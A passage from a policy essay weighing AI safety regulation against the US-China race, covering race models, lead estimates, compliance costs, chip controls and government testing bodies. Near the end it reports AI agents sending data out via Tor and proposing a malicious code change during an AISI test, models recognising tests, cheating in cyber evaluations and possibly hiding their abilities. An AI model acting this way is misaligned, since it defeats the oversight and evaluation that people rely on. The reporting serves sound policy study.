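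| Own behaviour | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 59 | 5.4 |
| Careless, with a 30% chance of a setback | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Careless, with a 70% chance of a setback | 36.5 | 20.4 |

At 30% this is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that made its own company be careful while a foreign rival was careless would cut the company's payoff from 47.6 to 5.4. The rival would gain by breaking a promise to be careful, so a promise would not help much and someone would have to change the payoffs. If both companies are in the same country, a fine of more than 42.2 for careless development makes care the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. No authority can impose such a fine on both the United States and China.

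At a risk of 70%, the game becomes a stag hunt. A company does better to be careful if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will be careful too. The regulator's job is then to create that confidence through inspections, published test results or domestic rules that foreigners can see working. Strict rules at home could even make a rival more willing to hold back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would only give it a chance to get ahead. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of about 51.5%, and above about 92% a company does best to be careful whatever its rival does.

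The setback in this game hurts only the company that causes it, but an AI disaster could hurt everyone. A state that counts only its own share of the damage will be more willing to risk one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model where a disaster would end the profits of two competing firms. The firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and disaster can strike only when the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at every stage is no longer in both firms' interest, though a firm far ahead of safety knowledge may still press on. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one such case, a leader that slows down alone for a while and then resumes racing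 earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to keep both racing, although both would prefer to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous. But teams in the older model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only alarm them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so the prospect of discovery deters cheating. AI companies and governments behave more like these firms. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*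 (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy.

Some of the pressure to cut safety comes from competition between companies in the same country, which their government can regulate without other countries' consent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs whose AI does a growing share of the research. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative than the individual figures.

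One lab slowing down alone achieves much less in Gan's model, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little change of pace from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. A binding national rule would remove the contest among American labs but not the one with Chinese labs, and Gan's figures do not show how much of the benefit would then remain.

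### Is AI a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson argue that neither side can win an AI race. The space race had an obvious end, when someone reached the Moon, but countries will go on accumulating military AI without a comparable endpoint. Knowledge also spreads quickly. DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first, although OpenAI had said little about its methods. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software. They also worry that talk of a race creates one, as each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat.

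In the models' terms, they are claiming that decisiveness is low. If they are right, a state gains less by cutting safety than officials imagine. But a race can be dangerous even if nobody can win it outright. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no final prize, only profits that rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's, and firms still race when the danger looks small. Governments also act on what they believe, even if it is wrong. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the US-China race as real and likely to intensify.

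The most serious reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI could soon do AI research, so a small lead would grow by itself. Under Gan's assumptions, for example, labs working at full speed would take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. A three-month lead would be about 4% of the scale at the start, but when the leader finished, a rival three months behind would be only halfway. Leaks may also slow down, because a lab that keeps its best model for internal research gives competitors no answers to copy. They would have to steal the model or work out the method themselves.

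Arbel and Tokson answer that such a lead would last only if progress kept accelerating. They expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity eventually limiting progress, and they think a competitor would catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. That may be true in the long run, but a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the leader used it to disable its rival's AI programme or armed forces. Arbel and Tokson accept that winning would require something of this kind, and point out that it could provoke a nuclear war.

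Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the case for racing into four claims that people usually treat as one. They are that AI could give one state a decisive advantage over all others, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States can get it soon enough, and that racing is still the best plan after rivals react. Self-improving AI mainly supports the first and third claims. Even then, a much stronger state may not prevail, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If the third claim is false, a race could leave the United States and its rival better armed but neither in control, much as in the Cold War.

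States have reason to care who is ahead if a lead could be decisive, but that is a poor reason to relax safety rules, because the models suggest that rivals take the greatest risks when winning would be decisive. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when a lead would be most valuable. A state ahead at that point could use some of its lead to slow down and check its systems, but only if it was confident that the lead was real.

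## Does safety regulation cost a country its lead?

A government can give up part of its lead for safety, but it needs to know roughly how long the lead is and how much a rule would shorten it. The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri criticises makes sense only if all three of its assumptions hold: a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and moving faster improves security more than losing safeguards harms it.

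### How far ahead is the United States?

CAISI measures how far a new Chinese model lags by finding the age of the American model that matches it on the same tests. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber abilities. UK AISI put it four to seven months behind in cyber, depending on the test. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

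In July, Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the site Arena, while costing 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, wrote that China had caught up. But government testers found that K3 trailed the best American models in cyber capabilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 real software flaws, the best American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

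Both views can be right, because the gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 vary a lot:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for high schools | 98.6 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on software flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

On the easier tests every good model scores close to 100, so the gap between American and Chinese models nearly disappears. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Abiri cites 1.7% on one popular ranking as early as February 2025. These percentages don't reliably show how many months separate the two countries.

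In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. That five-month gap is within the range UK AISI had already measured, so it mostly confirms the earlier finding rather than showing that the lead has collapsed. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than they suggest.

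The American lead is much larger in computing power than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Abiri points out that a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only months in models.

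No single ability has stayed exclusive for long, but the United States has stayed ahead throughout because its companies kept advancing. Anyone who hopes to win first and regulate afterwards may therefore never find a safe time to start. Even so, a short lead has some value. A country that stays five months ahead has five months to fix the weaknesses its newest models can exploit before a rival's models can exploit them too.

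### How a rival catches up

Distillation is the channel that worries Washington most. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The expensive American model had to solve each problem only once, and the team could then reuse its answers. Distillation passes on only selected skills from the stronger model, and the developer still needs chips. The researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

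It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Sources disagree, and each side has an interest in its answer. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Theft would be faster, since a stolen copy of a model's weights would end the lead in that model at once. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach that exposed details of OpenAI's work and the leak that year of Meta's LLaMA model, which outsiders quickly built on. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Open-weight releases help followers too. Once Moonshot publishes its weights, a Chinese company that has fallen behind can start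 again from Moonshot's model.

Late in 2026 some of these channels began to narrow. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. These are forecasts, some from anonymous insiders. Z.ai also released a smaller model in November that it says performs like models about three to four times its size.

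If the forecasts are right, the length of a lead depends partly on policy, whereas Abiri treats fast catching up as inherent in software. The United States may be able to add months to its lead by blocking fraudulent accounts and restricting chips, and it could do both without dropping a safety rule.

### What safety rules cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much safety regulation would reduce America's lead. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties,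 and report alarming results.

He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a large company. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would be 0.1% of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He adds another 1% for what campaigners may want next, such as outside audits and chips whose location governments can verify. With that 2% spent on safety, America could train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

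Alexander does not convert this into time, but his assumptions make it possible. If a tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years, a 2% increase in cost is worth about 0.86% of that (log 1.02 ÷ log 10), so the safety rules would delay the United States by three to six days.

The $25 billion figure is a weak point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used only about $500 million of computing power, and $25 million would have been 5% of that. But a 5% increase equals only one to two weeks by the same conversion. More seriously, a budget may not capture delay at all.

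In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Scott Alexander's premises. His main objection is that compliance slows an organisation by far more than its share of the budget, because people have to wait for one another. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan argues that it strains the business by much more than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

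The Facebook comparison is suggestive, but Krishnan does not measure how much the company's lawyers slow it down, and it would employ many of them without any safety regulation. Alexander's allowance for delay is also based on little more than conversations with insiders, and neither writer has measured how fast a developer works with and without a rule.

Krishnan also argues that the answer depends on how one expects AI to develop. If AI soon starts to improve itself and China is close behind, every month matters and a rule that causes real delay could be disastrous. If progress is gradual, losing six months might be harmless. He doubts Alexander's claim that China is content to follow and concentrate on applications, because the Chinese government could change course quickly and the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence.

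Alexander and Krishnan agree on more than their exchange suggests. Alexander accepts that broad rules on the users of AI could do real damage, and cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such a law burdens thousands of small organisations in their use of AI, which is where China hopes to win, while a testing rule would apply only to a few very rich developers. Alexander adds that some safety rules may lengthen the lead. SB 53, for instance, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their weights because they are so valuable. This is true, but the companies bear only part of the loss if a foreign state steals them.

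### What happened in other industries

Most direct evidence on regulation and innovation comes from outside AI. Critics of European regulation usually cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri relies on, accepts that digital rights rules impose compliance costs, especially on small firms. But she attributes Europe's technology gap much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. This is a good argument against blaming the whole gap on the GDPR, but it leaves open how much investment the law discouraged, which a government would want to know.

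Abiri also makes a more ambitious claim, that regulation can pay for itself. He draws on the economist Michael Porter's hypothesis that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that can more than repay the cost of compliance. He cites an analysis of 58 studies in support and credits California's zero-emission mandate with starting the electric car boom. But a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which he also cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. This is stronger evidence that rules do little harm to competitiveness than that they make firms faster. Companies tend to innovate in ways that help them meet a rule, so a testing requirement would probably lead to better tests but not necessarily a stronger model. An AI developer with a six-month lead also lacks the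 years that carmakers had to adapt.

The benefits of regulatory sandboxes are easy to overstate. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority runs a sandbox that lets selected firms try out new products under supervision. Abiri reports that firms that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but an academic study he cites found that entering the sandbox raised funding by about 15%. Much of the larger difference is probably because the firms that got in and finished were already more likely to attract investment.

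Drug regulation suggests that a well-funded agency can work much faster without giving up its power to refuse approval. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines. But 9.9 months is longer than any of the recent estimates of America's lead over China, so an AI licensing authority would have to work several times faster than that.

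Chinese developers face regulatory delays too. Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. Later models often cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. A comparison that counts only American delays will exaggerate regulation's effect on the lead.

### A delay of 60 to 90 days

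Suppose an American company finishes a model six months before a Chinese rival can match it, and a new rule makes the company wait 90 days before release. If the rival advances independently, it will still match the model in month six. The American product then has the market to itself for three months instead of six, or for four months if the wait is 60 days.

Delaying a model's release shrinks the lead less if the rival partly copies the leader, because the rival cannot query the model until it is public. If half of the rival's catching up depends on that access, a 90-day delay also sets the rival back by 45 days.

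| Share of the rival's catching up that needs access | Rival matches the model after | Time alone on the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 3 months |
| Half | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| All | 9 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the delay doesn't shorten the company's time alone on the market, and its technical lead grows. That row is unrealistic, since Chinese developers do plenty of their own research and can keep distilling older models. But if better defences against distillation delayed GLM-5.5, the first row is wrong for Z.ai as well. The example also assumes that nobody steals the weights or leaks the answers that customers with early access receive.

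Delaying each release by 90 days reduces the company's sales but has little effect on the country's strategic power, provided that training and internal use continue. The loss does not grow from one model to the next, because every release is delayed by the same 90 days.

A wait before training the next model shrinks a country's lead much more, because the delays add up. If both sides need six months for each new generation and only the leader has to pause for 90 days in between, a six-month lead is gone after 18 months. With a 60-day pause, it lasts two years. Restricting internal use has a similar effect when a company relies on its newest model to build the next one. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such a wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but only before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

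Z.ai has briefly tried the less damaging kind of delay. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

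### Keeping a lead by controlling chips

A government can also protect its lead by slowing its rival, which does not require looser safety rules at home. Alexander thinks this matters far more than anything in the safety bills. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped and ten times as much if it continued at the usual rate. If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its best chips, the ratio could fall to about 1.7. By the conversion used above, a lasting fall from ten to 1.7 would shorten the lead by nine to 18 months, compared with a few days for the safety rules. The projections cover only new chips, not the total stock, so the full effect would take time.

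Some people reply that shortages only make Chinese engineers more resourceful. Alexander asks whether America should then pass much stricter safety rules so that its own engineers could benefit from a shortage too, and says these people don't take their argument that far. DeepSeek built a competitive model with weaker chips designed to comply with the controls, but it would presumably have done better with stronger ones. Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander about much else, also thinks chip embargoes are probably a good idea.

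American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was well above the earlier limits, to approved customers in China. In November 2026 his administration tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

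Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

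Enforcement is the weak part of export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, nearly 900 times the new threshold. Alexander puts the export control bureau's funding at about $50 million a year, which experts told him was too little. House Democrats are asking for records of an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

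Chip controls reduce American companies' revenue, push China to buy from Huawei, and may increase the hostility that makes a race more dangerous. But a government that says it can't adopt a testing rule because of China, while allowing large chip sales to China, is giving up much more of its lead than it would by adopting the rule.

### Does the extra speed make a country safer?

A rule that shortens a country's lead can still be worthwhile if it removes more danger at home than the rival's progress adds. Abiri believes deregulation makes a country less safe on balance over any period. He expects it to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to give more people access to biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control. The short lead matters to his argument because, if other countries match each American advance within months, racing also makes hostile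 states and criminals more capable and leaves the gap between countries roughly unchanged.

This argument is convincing to the extent that rivals depend on copying. If China would soon have developed the same ability anyway, American restraint delays the danger only briefly and leaves defenders to face it with older tools. In an early example, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American testing rule would not have stopped that attack, and a longer American lead would have stopped it only if the banks had used the extra time to repair their systems.

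Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI gave it, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and in the Zhipu case this took only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. That is a safety reason to want the world to use American models. But the House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good. Dropping tests that add 1% to the cost of training would do little to change that choice.

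The effect of regulation on software security depends mainly on who gets a new model first. A comparable open-weight model arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, so defenders with access from the start had that long to fix the flaws it could find. Making them wait 90 days would have taken away more than half of that time, but delaying access for everyone else would not have reduced it.

For other dangers, the key figures are missing. Suppose a rule uses up one week of a 26-week lead and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If every week of the lead is equally valuable, the rule is worth having unless the whole lead is worth more than 26% of what the catastrophe would destroy. But the one percentage point is assumed, because nobody has measured how much such a rule lowers the risk. Developers can count the dangerous abilities their tests find, but not the disasters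 those tests prevent. Alexander suggests that rules costing 1% would be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe, but the halving is also an assumption.

The value of a week's lead is just as uncertain, and it could rise sharply if AI starts to improve itself. Even so, anyone who opposes a testing rule on security grounds, when the rule is expected to take only a few days, has to believe that testing achieves almost nothing, that a few days are worth a great deal, or that the delay will be much longer than estimated. Someone can oppose a unilateral halt to training without believing any of these things, because a halt would cause a delay of months.

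## Do governments have the expertise and access to regulate?

A testing rule is only as good as the people who carry it out. In the United States, that job falls mainly to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Britain it falls to AISI, and in the European Union to the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission. AISI probably knows the most about frontier models, while the AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers.

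### Money, people and powers

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 in total, so the whole budget would cover about 43 of them. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it wrote that request before Mythos appeared.

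IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP is campaigning for a bigger CAISI, but Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs even more, close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

Britain's AISI is much better funded for its country's size than its American counterpart. In 2025, its recruitment pages listed a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending.

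The European Commission reported in 2025 that the AI Office employed more than 125 people, but many of them promote European AI or work on other parts of the AI Act. That year the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But the law gives the Commission strong powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

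| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $15 million (2026) | About £66 million (2025) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Money for about 43 at most | Over 100 technical (2025) | Over 125 in all roles (2025) |
| Top of the usual pay range | $195,200 | About £145,000 | EU civil service scales |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Early notice of large models, but duties centre on the market |
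| Power over a release | None | None | Can require withdrawal, backed by fines |

### From access to decision

AISI's test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how a government evaluation works. The developer first has to agree to it. AISI's partnerships with companies are voluntary, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary too. Chinese open-weight models can be tested without the developer's agreement because anyone can download them. OpenAI gave AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. Testers want this because safeguards can fail, and they learn little about how well a model could hack if it refuses to help.

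AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a way into this network, so the models had to find one.

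The GPT-6.2 Astra tests ran from November 10 to 13. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

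How far this applies to real companies is less certain. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences but no security team watching. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The lack of a security team is probably the biggest limitation, since defenders would have a reasonable chance of noticing an intruder who needs 15 hours. But AISI calls the result a minimum, because the models might do better with a different setup or a larger computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

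AISI judged its test results against OpenAI's own threshold, which the company could change without asking a government. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cyber ability is "Critical", the top level, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general instruction. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly on the second condition.

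OpenAI published its own safety report on November 17, four days after AISI's tests ended, and launched the model at about the same time. AISI published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after customers got the model.

OpenAI also decided whether to release the model. It told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader help with cybersecurity. AISI could brief ministers and warn the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which told organisations to reassess their defences, but no British law let AISI delay the release or set conditions on it. CAISI would have been in the same position, although other parts of the US government can use national security laws against a developer. In the EU, a result like this could support a formal demand that OpenAI reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

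### What officials cannot see

The biggest gap is models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than the company's best public model at the time. No American or British testing body had a legal right to examine it. The EU's rules centre on models that companies put on the European market, so they may also miss models used only internally.

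The nonprofit METR has seen more of this internal use than most public bodies could demand to see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access voluntarily, so one with something serious to hide could have declined.

Officials also know little about developers' training plans, which matters because good tests take a long time to build. AISI expected its Zero Energy range to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Advance notice of training plans might not have revealed exactly which abilities would emerge, but it would have helped AISI decide how hard to make the range. The AI Act does require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

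Governments also lack direct access to companies' incident logs, which proved valuable to UK AISI after an accident in its own testing. On July 28, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, AISI found that an AI agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests. It later published an investigation of why the model had done this. AISI could reconstruct what happened because it held the logs, but if the same thing happened inside a company, it would depend on the company to report it. The accident is also a reason for caution about giving every agency dangerous models to test, and AISI has since changed its security arrangements.

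Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In April, an open-source agent in a sealed AISI test environment identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite precautions. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. These problems are worse for some tests than others. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the ability to do so, even if it knows the network is fake. But a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being watched, and it may be hiding its abilities when it fails.

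### What outside reviewers can establish

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is useful evidence on how much outsiders can find out. Anthropic had argued in its August report that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

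They reached these conclusions using only the internal version of the report. That access still helped, because examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. But a reviewer who only reads a company's argument can't verify the underlying facts, only judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it didn't redact anything.

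Anthropic gave METR much more access in October. *Anthropic gives six METR staff near-employee access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reports that six people from METR could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, with more access, METR could also dispute a specific judgement by the company. It thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

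The public has to trust METR's judgement, though, because it can't examine much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company with competitors, and a government would have the same concern about China.

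Even perfect access would not let regulators assess every risk. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that nobody has an accepted method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there are clear claims to audit. The lack of an accepted method is a strong argument for publishing evidence, since researchers can't improve methods they never see, but a weaker argument against inspection, because an inspector could still check whether a company's monitoring works as described.

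### How rivalry changes the testers

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. In February of that year, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change but that the new focus would protect citizens from people who would use AI against them. The government added that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

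The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* (Robertson) describes a shift from general safety towards national security and American dominance of AI standards. CAISI's official duties now include defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In late 2026 the government renamed it again, to CAISSI, after adopting the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

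AISI's work changed less than CAISI's after the two bodies were renamed. AISI still studies loss of control, including whether models would sabotage safety research, and in February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects. CAISI has instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. These dangers are serious and relatively easy to test, since a model either completes the attack or doesn't. But most of the evidence on loss of control is still indirect, so an agency that waits until a risk is demonstrable will be late to address it.

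Rivalry has also brought CAISI supporters it might not otherwise have. Of the $27 million requested for 2027, $16 million is for testing frontier systems quickly, examining Chinese models and comparing progress in different countries. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for more money for CAISI, more secure computing for sensitive work, and protection from political turnover. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed CAISI's focus on security but asked Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority. A testing body meant only to slow companies down would probably not attract such a broad coalition.

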